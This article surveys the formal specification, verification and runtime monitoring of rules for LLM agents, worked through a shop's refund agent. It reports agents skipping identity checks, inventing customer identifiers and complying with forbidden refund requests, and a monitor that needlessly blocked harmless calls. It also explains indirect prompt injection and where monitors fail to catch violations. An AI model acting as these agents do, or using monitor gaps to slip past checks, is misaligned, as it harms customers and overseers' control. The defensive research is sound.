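Let `check` be true at any step where `verify_identity` returns a match, and let `refund` be true at any step where the agent calls `issue_refund`. A first attempt at the shop's rule is:

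> ¬refund U check

This forbids refunds until a check succeeds, but it also requires a successful check in every run. If Dana only asks about opening hours, the agent has no reason to check her identity, and the run breaks the rule. The shop has to allow runs that never reach a refund:

> (¬refund U check) or G ¬refund

Some people find it easier to write rules about the past, such as "at every refund, a check has already succeeded". *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes a past-time version of the logic that looks backward from the end of the trace.

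### Running two traces through an automaton

Software can turn any rule in this logic into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace one action at a time and changes state according to a table. The shop's rule needs three states.

| Current state | After a successful check | After a refund | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked | Checked | Violated | Not checked |
| Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
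| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A trace obeys the rule if it ends in either of the first two states. Here are Dana's two original traces:

| Step | Correct trace | State | Faulty trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` | Not checked | `find_customer` | Not checked |
| 2 | `verify_identity` → match | Checked | `get_order` | Not checked |
| 3 | `get_order` | Checked | `issue_refund` | Violated |
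| 4 | `issue_refund` | Checked | `send_email` | Violated |
| 5 | `send_email` | Checked | | |

The faulty trace breaks the rule at step 3, and no later action can repair it. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) calls this kind of unrecoverable state a sink. According to the same paper, an automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, so developers do better with several short rules than one long one.

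Some rules can't fail partway through a run. For example, "every refund is eventually followed by an email", or G(refund → F email), can't be judged until the run ends, because the email might still come. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agent traces, therefore checks such rules only when the trace is complete.

### The right check for the wrong customer

Suppose Dana, customer C118, passes the identity check and then gives order number 8850, which belongs to customer C204. The agent reads that order and refunds a €90 lamp. The automaton goes from "not checked" to "checked" and accepts the refund, because the rule requires only that somebody has passed a check. The shop has refunded a customer who didn't complain, and the agent may have told Dana what a stranger bought.

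The repaired rule names the customer. For every customer c:

> (¬refund(c) U check(c)) or G ¬refund(c)

Here `check(c)` means `verify_identity` returned a match for c, and `refund(c)` means the agent called `issue_refund` on an order belonging to c. The software runs a separate copy of the automaton for each customer in the trace. The copy for C118 ends in "checked", but the copy for C204 goes straight from "not checked" to "violated". Elkoussy and Perez handle variables similarly, by substituting each value found in the trace and checking the resulting formulas one by one.

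The refund request contains an order number but no customer, so the software has to look up the order's owner. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for a retail agent. Before the agent reads an order, it must have found the user by email, and the shop's records must show that the order exists and belongs to that user. This rule would have stopped the agent from telling Dana what a stranger bought. The shop still needs a separate rule for refunds, since an agent could request one without reading the order first.

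### What different advance checks prove

Each method in the table proves something only if a person or program has first described part of the system correctly.

| Method | What it checks | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning formalism | one plan, with each action's preconditions and effects | every action can run, and the plan reaches its goal | whether the actions really behave as described |
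| Model checking | a finite model of the system and a temporal rule | no path through the model breaks the rule | whether the model matches the system |
| Analysis of workflow graphs | the steps and the arrows between them | for example, no dead ends and no way around a required step | what the model decides within a step |
| Type-checking | a program that calls the tools | every call uses an available tool and the right kinds of values | whether the values are correct |
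| Program proof | a function and its stated conditions | the function meets the conditions for every allowed input | whether the conditions express what people wanted |

#### Plans with preconditions and effects

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, write the effect of action a on state s as:

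> new state = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In the shop, a successful `verify_identity` adds the fact "C118 verified". A refund on order 7719 has two preconditions, "7719 belongs to C118" and "C118 verified". To check a plan, software starts with the initial facts and applies the actions in order, stopping if a precondition is missing. It rejects Dana's faulty trace at the refund because nothing has added "C118 verified". It also rejects the refund on order 8850 because C204 isn't verified.

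A conventional planning program can also search for a sequence that reaches the goal, so the language model only has to describe the problem. However, classical planning requires each action to have one known result, and a PIN may or may not match when it is checked. The proof that the plan works therefore covers only the case where the PIN matches.

#### Every path through a workflow

A model checker can cover both results because it explores all the paths in a finite model. It pairs each step of the workflow with each state of the rule's automaton and works out which pairs a run can reach. The shop's refund workflow has six steps and two endings, and the automaton has three states, so there are at most 24 pairs.

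Suppose a developer adds a shortcut for regular customers, from `find_customer` straight to `get_order`. The checker follows it and finds this path:

1. `find_customer`, not checked
2. `get_order`, not checked
3. the model picks the damaged item, not checked
4. `issue_refund`, violated

It reports the path as a counterexample, even if no test has ever used the shortcut. Without the shortcut, it finds no such path.

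Traditional model checkers require users to describe the system in the checker's own language. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) needed about 60 lines to describe an eight-step email workflow this way. Their tool instead extracts the graph automatically from workflows built with any of four common agent frameworks.

Agentproof also checks for structural faults, which it can detect without a temporal rule. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The workflow then drafts the replies but never sends them, and nobody gets an error message. In another, a group of brainstorming agents take turns forever because no path leads to the exit.

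Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, and ten had no step for human approval. These figures don't show how common such faults are, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included known mistakes. Some of the ten did low-risk work that arguably needed no approval. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, while the 18 workflows had between 5 and 12 nodes each.

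The basic approval check passes if the graph contains a human step anywhere, even on a branch unrelated to the risky action. A stricter option deletes all the human steps and tests whether the risky action is still reachable. The shop could test its identity rule the same way, by deleting `verify_identity` and looking for any remaining path to the refund.

Agentproof's graph events record which tool a step calls, but not the call's arguments or result. Agentproof therefore can't detect that the agent checked C118 but refunded C204, or that the workflow continued after the PIN failed to match. It also treats every branch as possible, so it may report paths that no real run would take.

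#### Type-checking a program before it runs

When the model writes a program, its code can be checked as well as its graph. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the code with the compiler for the programming language Scala. A developer marks a place in a program where the model should supply code and states what type of value the code must return. When execution reaches that place, the model writes the code, and the compiler checks it against the surrounding program. If the check fails, none of the new code runs, and the model gets the compiler's error messages and tries again.

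In one of the paper's examples, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code before it runs, so the balance is still 100. In a language that finds such errors only while the code is running, the subtraction would already have happened. In the shop, the same kind of mistake could crash the program after it paid Dana but before it sent her email.

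The shop could also use types to enforce the order of actions. If `verify_identity` returned a special value after a match, and `issue_refund` required that value as an argument, a program that skipped the check wouldn't compile. The refund tool would still have to compare the verified customer with the order's owner at run time, because the value has the same type for every customer.

The main limit of type checking is that, as Zhao and colleagues write, "Well-typed is not correct." The compiler accepts either €40 or €65, even if only one is right, because both are amounts of money.

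Checking also came with lower performance in the researchers' tests. On 392 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper's abstract calls the result "on par with the baseline agent", which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote for the retail tasks, and 89% of a weaker model's code for the telecom tasks. The researchers suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training, so the loss might be smaller in a more familiar language.

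#### Proving the rule's own code

VeriGuard proves properties of the code that decides whether an action may go ahead. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe an offline stage that takes place before the agent is in use:

1. A user states a rule in plain language and supplies a description of the agent.
2. A language model writes a Python function that applies the rule, along with formal conditions that the function must meet.
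3. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading.
4. A model writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
5. A verification program called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the function or the conditions.

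During a run, the system calls the finished function before each action. For the shop, the function might compare the verified customer with the order's owner and allow a refund only if they match. A proof would cover every possible pair of customers, unlike a set of tests.

But the proof doesn't cover where those two values come from. In VeriGuard, a language model extracts them from the agent's messages and other data during the run. If the model wrongly extracts C118 as the owner of order 8850, the function will allow the refund even though it applies the rule correctly. The shop can avoid this by having the harness take both values from its own records.

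The experiments also don't show how much the proof adds. The researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time and report that successful attacks fell to zero before the proof stage. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

### When the formal rule means something else

The user still has to confirm that VeriGuard's conditions match the plain-language rule, which no proof can establish. Zuo and colleagues built Planetarium to measure how often models get such translations right. They paired 145,918 formal planning problems with plain-language descriptions, using three standard puzzles, such as stacking blocks. Models had to write the formal problem from the description. A program then tested whether the result was equivalent to the reference problem, allowing for different valid forms.

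| Result | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Well formed | 96.1% |
| Solvable by a planner | 94.4% |
| Equivalent to the intended problem | 24.8% |

Most of GPT-4o's problems could therefore be solved, but they were different from the intended ones. The best model the researchers trained for the task, a version of Gemma 2 27B, got 34.2% right.

These figures come from a paper first published in July 2024 and revised in February 2025, so they are probably out of date for the leading models. They may also overstate how often models misunderstood the goal. Zuo and colleagues attribute a significant share of the errors to models using a more familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one in the prompt.

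More recent results are encouraging but measure other things. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate plain-language policies into the team's rule language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 scored 96.3% at judging whether plans conformed to their specifications. But that study's researchers didn't verify that the formal models GPT-5 generated had the intended meaning.

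People make translation mistakes too. One of Agentproof's sample rules, labelled "Deploy approval", requires an approval after a software deployment and before the next one. A team could deploy before getting approval, and a single deployment with no approval would never trigger a violation. The tool's rule language has no past-time operators and can't put "not" inside an "until" rule, so a developer can't directly write a rule that approval must come first. The shop's refund rule has the same form and the same problem.

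The retail rule from Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, is stricter than its policy. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the formal version accepts only email. The rule may be a simplified example, but a shop that used it would block customers who gave their name and postcode, as the policy allows.

Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by having developers write rules in terms of the tools and their arguments. This is practical for a shop with five tools and a few rules. The developer should also test each rule on short traces with known answers, including some the rule must reject. A trace in which the agent checks C118 but refunds C204 would have exposed the flaw in the first refund rule.

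### The evidence for these methods

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, and included 38 studies. They graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate certainty. They rated two claims "moderate", seven "very low" and none "high". Agentproof's speed and the Planetarium percentages were both rated "very low", mainly because each rests on a single study in a narrow setting.

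Even these grades are fairly generous, because the reviewers started every claim at "high" and marked it down from there, while GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low". They say readers who prefer the stricter practice should lower each grade by one level.

The review is a useful guide to the field, but its counts could easily have come out differently. One person did the original screening, and the team didn't register its plan in advance or keep the individual screening records. In September, three of the authors repeated the search and screened the results separately. Their decisions agreed well, but their search found only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found ten eligible papers that the first search should have found, and all three screeners rejected three papers that the review had included.

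### Plans that don't exist before the run

The shop can check every path through its fixed refund workflow, but a step-by-step agent creates its path as it goes. Dantas and colleagues consider this the usual case in practice, and note that analyzing a finite graph can't cover a plan the model hasn't made yet.

A developer could still draw the free agent as a graph, with one step for the model and arrows to all five tools and back. But this graph allows the tools in any order, so a checker would report that a refund can come before the identity check. The report would be correct but not very useful, because every free agent with these tools would get the same one.

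A proof can also stop holding during a run, because some frameworks let a workflow add agents or change its connections while it is running. Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantees no longer hold after such a change unless the tool checks the new graph. Long plans are also difficult for model checking. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while long software tasks can take hundreds.

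For a free agent, the shop can prove a property of the refund tool instead of the plan. If the code enforces the identity condition in the refund contract, no refund can go out before the right check, whatever calls the model makes and in whatever order. This holds for plans of any length if the code is correct and the agent has no other way to send money. Dana may still not get her refund, because the model may keep making payment calls that the code rejects.

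## Enforcing the rules while the agent runs

A check inside the refund tool protects refunds, but some of the shop's rules involve several tools. For example, the agent must email the customer after every refund. A runtime monitor is software that checks each proposed action before it runs. It can enforce such rules in one place, even when nobody knows the sequence of actions in advance.

### Dana's refund under a monitor

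The monitor goes through the same steps for every action:

1. The model requests an action, and the harness holds the request instead of running it.
2. The monitor looks up the facts that the rules depend on, such as who owns the order.
3. It works out which state each rule would be in if the action ran.
4. If the action breaks no rule, the harness runs it. Otherwise the monitor blocks it, corrects its arguments or suggests another action.
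5. Once the action has run, the monitor updates the rules' states from the result. An identity check with the wrong PIN, for instance, doesn't count as a check.

Dana's faulty run would go differently if the shop enforced three rules: the order's owner must pass an identity check before a refund, the refund can't exceed the price of the listed items, and an email must follow the refund.

| The model requests | Identity rule afterward | The monitor's response |
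|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | not checked | allows it |
| `get_order`(7719) | not checked | allows it |
| `issue_refund`(7719, kettle, €65) | not checked | blocks it and suggests `verify_identity` for C118 |
| `verify_identity`(C118, PIN) → match | checked | allows it |
| `issue_refund`(7719, kettle, €65) | checked | blocks it and suggests €40 |
| `issue_refund`(7719, kettle, €40) | checked | allows it |
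| the end of the run | checked | refuses, because no email has gone out |
| `send_email` | checked | allows it |

The monitor could also change €65 to €40 itself, but a suggestion is safer. If Dana had reported that the cups were broken too, the right correction would be to add them to the list, not to lower the amount.

The email rule is harder to enforce than the other two because the monitor can stop the run from ending but can't make the model send the email.

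### Safe success rate

A monitor that blocked every refund would prevent every wrong refund and be useless. A better measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule on the way. For n tasks, it is

> safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

where each success and each violation is either 1 or 0. If the agent handles 80 of 100 complaints correctly but skips the identity check in 15 of those 80, its success rate is 80% and its safe success rate is 65%.

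Blocking the 15 improper refunds turns unsafe successes into failures. The safe success rate rises only if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish the task.

### Rules with a trigger

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In their main example, an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the action, run a different one or have a language model re-examine the plan. The shop could write:

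```
rule @identity_before_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !owner_has_passed_check
enforce invoke_action(ask_customer_for_pin)
end
```

The developer still has to write the code behind `owner_has_passed_check`, which must search the trace for a match with the right customer.

Checking a rule takes milliseconds. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code that agents tried to run, and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robots, 96% of the interventions were justified, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. These figures don't measure how many tasks the agents could still complete safely.

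### Searching for an action that the rules allow

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built around their rule language, adds the proposed call to the trace. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call.

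With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete a rejected call while the model is writing and have the model continue from that point, with a penalty on the choice that failed. Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C sends those models the whole prompt again.

GPT-5 is a closed model, so its results come from prompting it again. Agent-C raised the share of its runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100%. It also raised "utility", the paper's term for what is in effect the safe success rate, from 66.1% to 70.6%. That rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on retail tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks. Weighting these results by the number of tasks gives overall rates of about 61% and 64%, so the paper's overall figures look somewhat too high, though the rate still improved.

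The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C never runs a call that its rules forbid. It doesn't measure how well those rules express the company's policy.

The monitor was most useful against dishonest customers. In one test, a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply even though its instructions forbade it. Sonnet 4.5 carried out 29% of the harmful retail requests without a monitor and none with Agent-C. However, the protection increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

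### Telling the agent what to do next

Agent-C leaves the model to find a permitted action. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) adds a monitor that names one. Before the agent is in use, Claude Opus 5 translates a company's manual into rules about the order and arguments of actions. Software then treats each task as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment determines their results. For every position in the game, it marks which actions would break a rule immediately, which would make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the task closer to completion.

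In one example, an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance. The monitor blocks the booking, quotes the rule from the manual, and returns the missing call, `check_distance`, with both cities filled in. If the order of actions is right but an argument is wrong, a solver looks for a value that the rules permit.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and reported pass^5. The table gives some of their results for agents that received this advice as text.

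| Model | Tasks | No monitor | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | retail | 21% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | airline | 55% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | bank | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | healthcare | 23% | 92% |

Haiku's improvement on retail tasks is well within the margin of error, but the small open models improved substantially on the bank and healthcare tasks.

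MENTOR also prevents an agent from finishing while a required action is outstanding. This block has a limit (25 tool calls in the retail and airline tests) because an agent that never performs the action would otherwise keep running until it used up its budget.

### One set of rules for scoring, blocking and training

Companies often test an agent against one description of the rules and enforce another. Elkoussy and Perez use the same rules for both, and also for training. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

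> 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

In the mildest form of enforcement, the monitor blocks a bad call and sends a warning, but allows the call if the model repeats it unchanged. This raised compliance for five of seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered it for the other two. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It did worse than both the mild setting and no enforcement for three models according to the published table (four in the paper's text). Ending the run leaves the agent no chance to recover, and in the shop it could also leave a customer with a refund but no email.

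The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a reward based mainly on its compliance score, but also on correct answers and similarity to a reference run. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and correct answers from 13% to 57%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. Because the reward combined all three, it is impossible to tell how much the rules contributed to these gains. The tools did only simple arithmetic, so the gains may not carry over to real tools.

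Using the same rules for testing, training and enforcement keeps them consistent, but it also means that a mistake in a rule affects all three. If the shop's identity rule accepts a check on the wrong customer, the monitor will allow the refund, the test will pass it and training will reward it.

### Warnings before a violation

Some violations develop over time, with no single call that a monitor can block. A household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on hasn't broken a rule yet, but it may not get back in time to turn it off. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates this kind of risk from past runs. It reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, counts how often one combination follows another, and uses the frequencies to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

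Suppose that in the shop's past traces, an agent that has read an order without checking identity checks it next in 30% of cases, requests a refund in 20%, and does something else that leaves the situation unchanged in 50%. The probability that it eventually requests a refund without a check is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of staying within the rules. If the shop requires at least 70%, the monitor reminds the agent about the PIN.

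In simulated driving, the method warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. With household agents, prompting the model again after a warning cut unsafe behavior by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent cut unsafe behavior by 94% but reduced task completion more.

The shop can enforce its identity rule without a forecast by blocking the refund when the request arrives. A forecast would be more useful for a deadline, such as replying to every customer within an hour. The frequencies describe the agent that produced the traces, so the shop would have to collect new traces after changing the agent's model.

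### The Verifier Tax study

The most pessimistic results about monitoring come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026), which tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In one design, the model acted without checks. In two others, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each proposed action, and in one of these the reviewer had an explicit list of policy rules. The reviewer sent rejected actions back with a reason, but after three rejections in a row the harness ran the last proposal anyway.

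The study reports that the reviewer intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely.

| Model and tasks | Success, no checks | Safe success, no checks | Success, with rules | Safe success, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
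| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that a blocked agent usually failed to find a permitted alternative. It repeated itself, stalled until it ran out of turns, or tried another route that also broke the rules. Sometimes it recovered. In one airline run, the reviewer rejected a booking change because nobody had checked the customer's identity, and the agent then asked for the missing details and finished the job.

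But safe success was just as rare in the table without any checks, so blocking didn't cause the low rates. Dantas and colleagues summarize the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), which these figures contradict. They also rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low", which is more helpful, since no one has replicated the study. Rejections also had little visible effect on completion. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of runs with no rejections or tool errors, and in 18.7% of runs with rejections alone.

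Much of the problem came from the reviewer missing the most common violation, invented identifiers. In one run without checks, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup worked, and the task counted as a success. The reviewer would probably have allowed this, because its instructions were to approve every lookup of a customer's identity.

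Invented or otherwise unsupported identifiers appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. This is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate unless that rate excludes most of these identifiers. The audit may also have been too strict, because it counted any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which, read literally, includes an order number the customer typed.

The clearest drawback was the extra computing, since the designs with a planner and a reviewer used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the one without.

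### Why other monitors did better

Kamath and colleagues got very different results on the same 115 retail tasks, even with a model smaller than either of those in the Verifier Tax study. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. DynaGuard is a language model trained to judge actions against a written policy.

| Monitor | What judges the action | After a violation | Runs that followed the rules | Safe success |
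|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| DynaGuard | a language model | error message | 69.2% | 7.2% |
| AgentSpec | handwritten rules | error message | 85.8% | 29.4% |
| Agent-C, prompting again | a solver | new attempt | 100% | 36.5% |
| Agent-C, during generation | a solver | rewritten call | 100% | 42.1% |

Model size therefore can't explain the difference between the studies. A small model can recover from a block, as Llama 3.1's results with MENTOR also suggest. Stronger models gain less from a monitor on ordinary tasks because they break fewer rules without one.

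The quality of the check seems to matter a lot. DynaGuard and AgentSpec both answered a violation with an error message, but DynaGuard's language model judgments lowered safe success, while AgentSpec's handwritten rules more than doubled it. A wrong judgment can leave an agent unable to proceed. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly judged that each one needed the user's confirmation.

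Offering an alternative probably helps too. Agent-C beat AgentSpec in the table, though part of its lead may come from better rules. Kamath and colleagues report that AgentSpec couldn't ensure an identity check, but Anand and colleagues found that its rules can take earlier calls into account. The result may therefore depend on who wrote the rules. AgentSpec was slightly ahead of Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B (38.7% to 35.8%).

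The comparison between AgentSpec and MENTOR is more direct, because the same automatic process produced the rules for both. On retail tasks, a small Gemma 4 model had a pass^5 of 16% with no monitor, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. On one travel task, AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class, and in five of the runs the agent never booked a flight.

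The tasks differed too. In the Verifier Tax study, a small model from 2024 played the customer, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less likely to spoil a conversation. MENTOR's tasks involved no conversation, and Anand and colleagues say MENTOR doesn't suit work that requires conversation. An agent that has to persuade a reluctant customer to give a PIN may do worse than their results suggest.

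The two versions of Agent-C in the table use the same model, rules and solver, so the gap of 5.6 percentage points between them suggests that the response to a violation itself affects the results. But both versions leave the model to find a permitted action, so the gap doesn't show how much a suggestion would add. The shop can measure that by running its own complaints through the agent twice with the same model and rules, once with a plain refusal and once with a message that names the missing step.

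### When a language model labels the events

Like VeriGuard, MENTOR relies on a language model to extract facts from ordinary text. Before the first action, the model turns the user's request into a record, such as a trip with `urgent=false`. Later, it sorts free-text results into fixed categories. If the model records a non-urgent trip as `urgent=true`, the monitor will allow a business-class flight that the manual forbids.

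Agent-C has a similar gap. Some τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` that records it in the trace. The solver can guarantee that this record comes before a cancellation, but not that the customer agreed. Having ordinary software collect the consent, for example through a button, would close the gap.

The shop's identity rule avoids this problem because it takes its facts from the shop's own systems. But a rule that allows refunds only for damaged goods relies on a model to decide whether Dana's message describes damage. If the model labels 2% of complaints about late deliveries as damage, the monitor will allow refunds on those complaints whenever the agent requests them. The shop can estimate that percentage from old complaints, but no proof about the rule will reduce it.

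## Permissions and data flow when actions are combined

The monitor's three rules all concern refunds, but the shop's agent can also do harm with actions that none of them restricts. For its work, it needs permission to read any order and email any customer. Suppose it reads order 8850, which belongs to customer C204, and puts the details in an email to Dana. The shop allowed both actions, but it never agreed to share another customer's purchase with Dana.

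Checking each action separately can't prevent this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes ordinary access control as a "gate" that controls only whether an agent may use a tool, and here both uses are allowed. To catch the leak, software has to track that the email's text came from C204's order.

An outsider can also cause such a leak on purpose. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text that strangers control, and a way to send information out. Restricting the agent to email doesn't help much, because confidential data can leave in a plausible-looking message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

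### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

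The user had no permission to change that file. The compiler did, but was supposed to use it only for its statistics. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to specify which one it was using for which file. The code had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its own permission.

Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorizes the holder to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would use its own token only for the statistics. A user without a token for the billing file could not have made the compiler write output there.

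The shop's agent also acts for a customer while using the shop's permissions, and it is easier to confuse than a compiler. The model reads each tool's result before choosing its next call, so if an order contains a gift message that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls for treating language models as an "inherently confusable deputy", because they don't distinguish instructions from data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce the risk and its impact rather than hope for a complete fix. The main defences therefore limit what a misled model can do.

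### Giving each task only the actions it needs

The simplest limit is to withhold whatever a task doesn't require, which security engineers call least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to the list of tools, each call, its arguments, the data a tool returns, and anything one agent delegates to another. For the shop, the arguments matter most. If `get_order` accepts only orders that belong to the customer in the current conversation, the agent can't read order 8850 while helping Dana. The tool can also leave the delivery address out of its result, since a refund doesn't require it.

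AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, shows the drawbacks of such limits. It has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and 629 cases in which planted text is meant to divert the agent. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on it with GPT-4.1.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
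|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | allows only the calls a task seems to need | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | fixes the program first, then controls data flow | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | holds doubtful actions until a second model judges them | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Progent uses a language model to work out from the user's request which calls an agent may make. It stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and lowered the task completion rate by less than five percentage points. It probably can't stop the rest without blocking legitimate work, because some tasks need the same actions as the attacks.

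Progent also depends on knowing in advance what a task needs. AgentDyn is a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers the next steps as it goes. An agent with Progent completed 5.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an agent without a defence.

A company can instead define roles beforehand and assign each task to one. *PRISM* (2026) learns the roles from experiments in which it removes tools and measures whether tasks still succeed. It cut the permissions per role by 78.3% and the "blast radius", its measure of potential damage, from 100% to 15.9%. With these roles, 78.2% of tasks succeeded.

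Dividing the tools among several agents doesn't remove the danger if the agents exchange information, since one can read the order and another can send the email. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes checking, before anything runs, how permissions held by different agents could combine.

### Labelling data by origin and secrecy

Some tasks, such as giving a courier Dana's address, require an agent to have both private data and a way to send it. Information-flow control allows this by labeling data and checking the labels each time before the data is sent.

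Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use one label for who may read a piece of data and another for whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

> readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose Dana and the shop's staff may read order 7719, while C204 and the staff may read order 8850. A summary of both orders may go only to the staff. The result is also untrusted if either piece was.

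Two rules use these labels. One allows data to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read it, which blocks the email to Dana. The other allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.

Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data out if either rule is satisfied. As *Flowsh* (2026) explains, data can therefore reach someone without permission to read it, provided that no outsider influenced the decision to send it. That makes sense for a personal assistant whose owner decides to share a private file. It is too weak for the shop, where the agent could mix up two orders without any outside influence, so the shop should always apply the rule about readers.

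A strict version of the rule about trust would block every refund, because each one starts with a message from a customer, which the shop can't treat as trusted. The fixed refund workflow is a reasonable exception, because the model only picks the item and code handles the payment. A misleading message could still get the wrong item refunded, but it couldn't redirect the money.

#### Labels that spread too far

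A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the cautious default is to give the output every label in that context. Under this default, once the agent has read one stranger's message, everything it writes counts as untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs actually affected an output. In its tests on AgentDojo, no attack got past the rule about trust. But the labels then depend on an estimate, which could be wrong.

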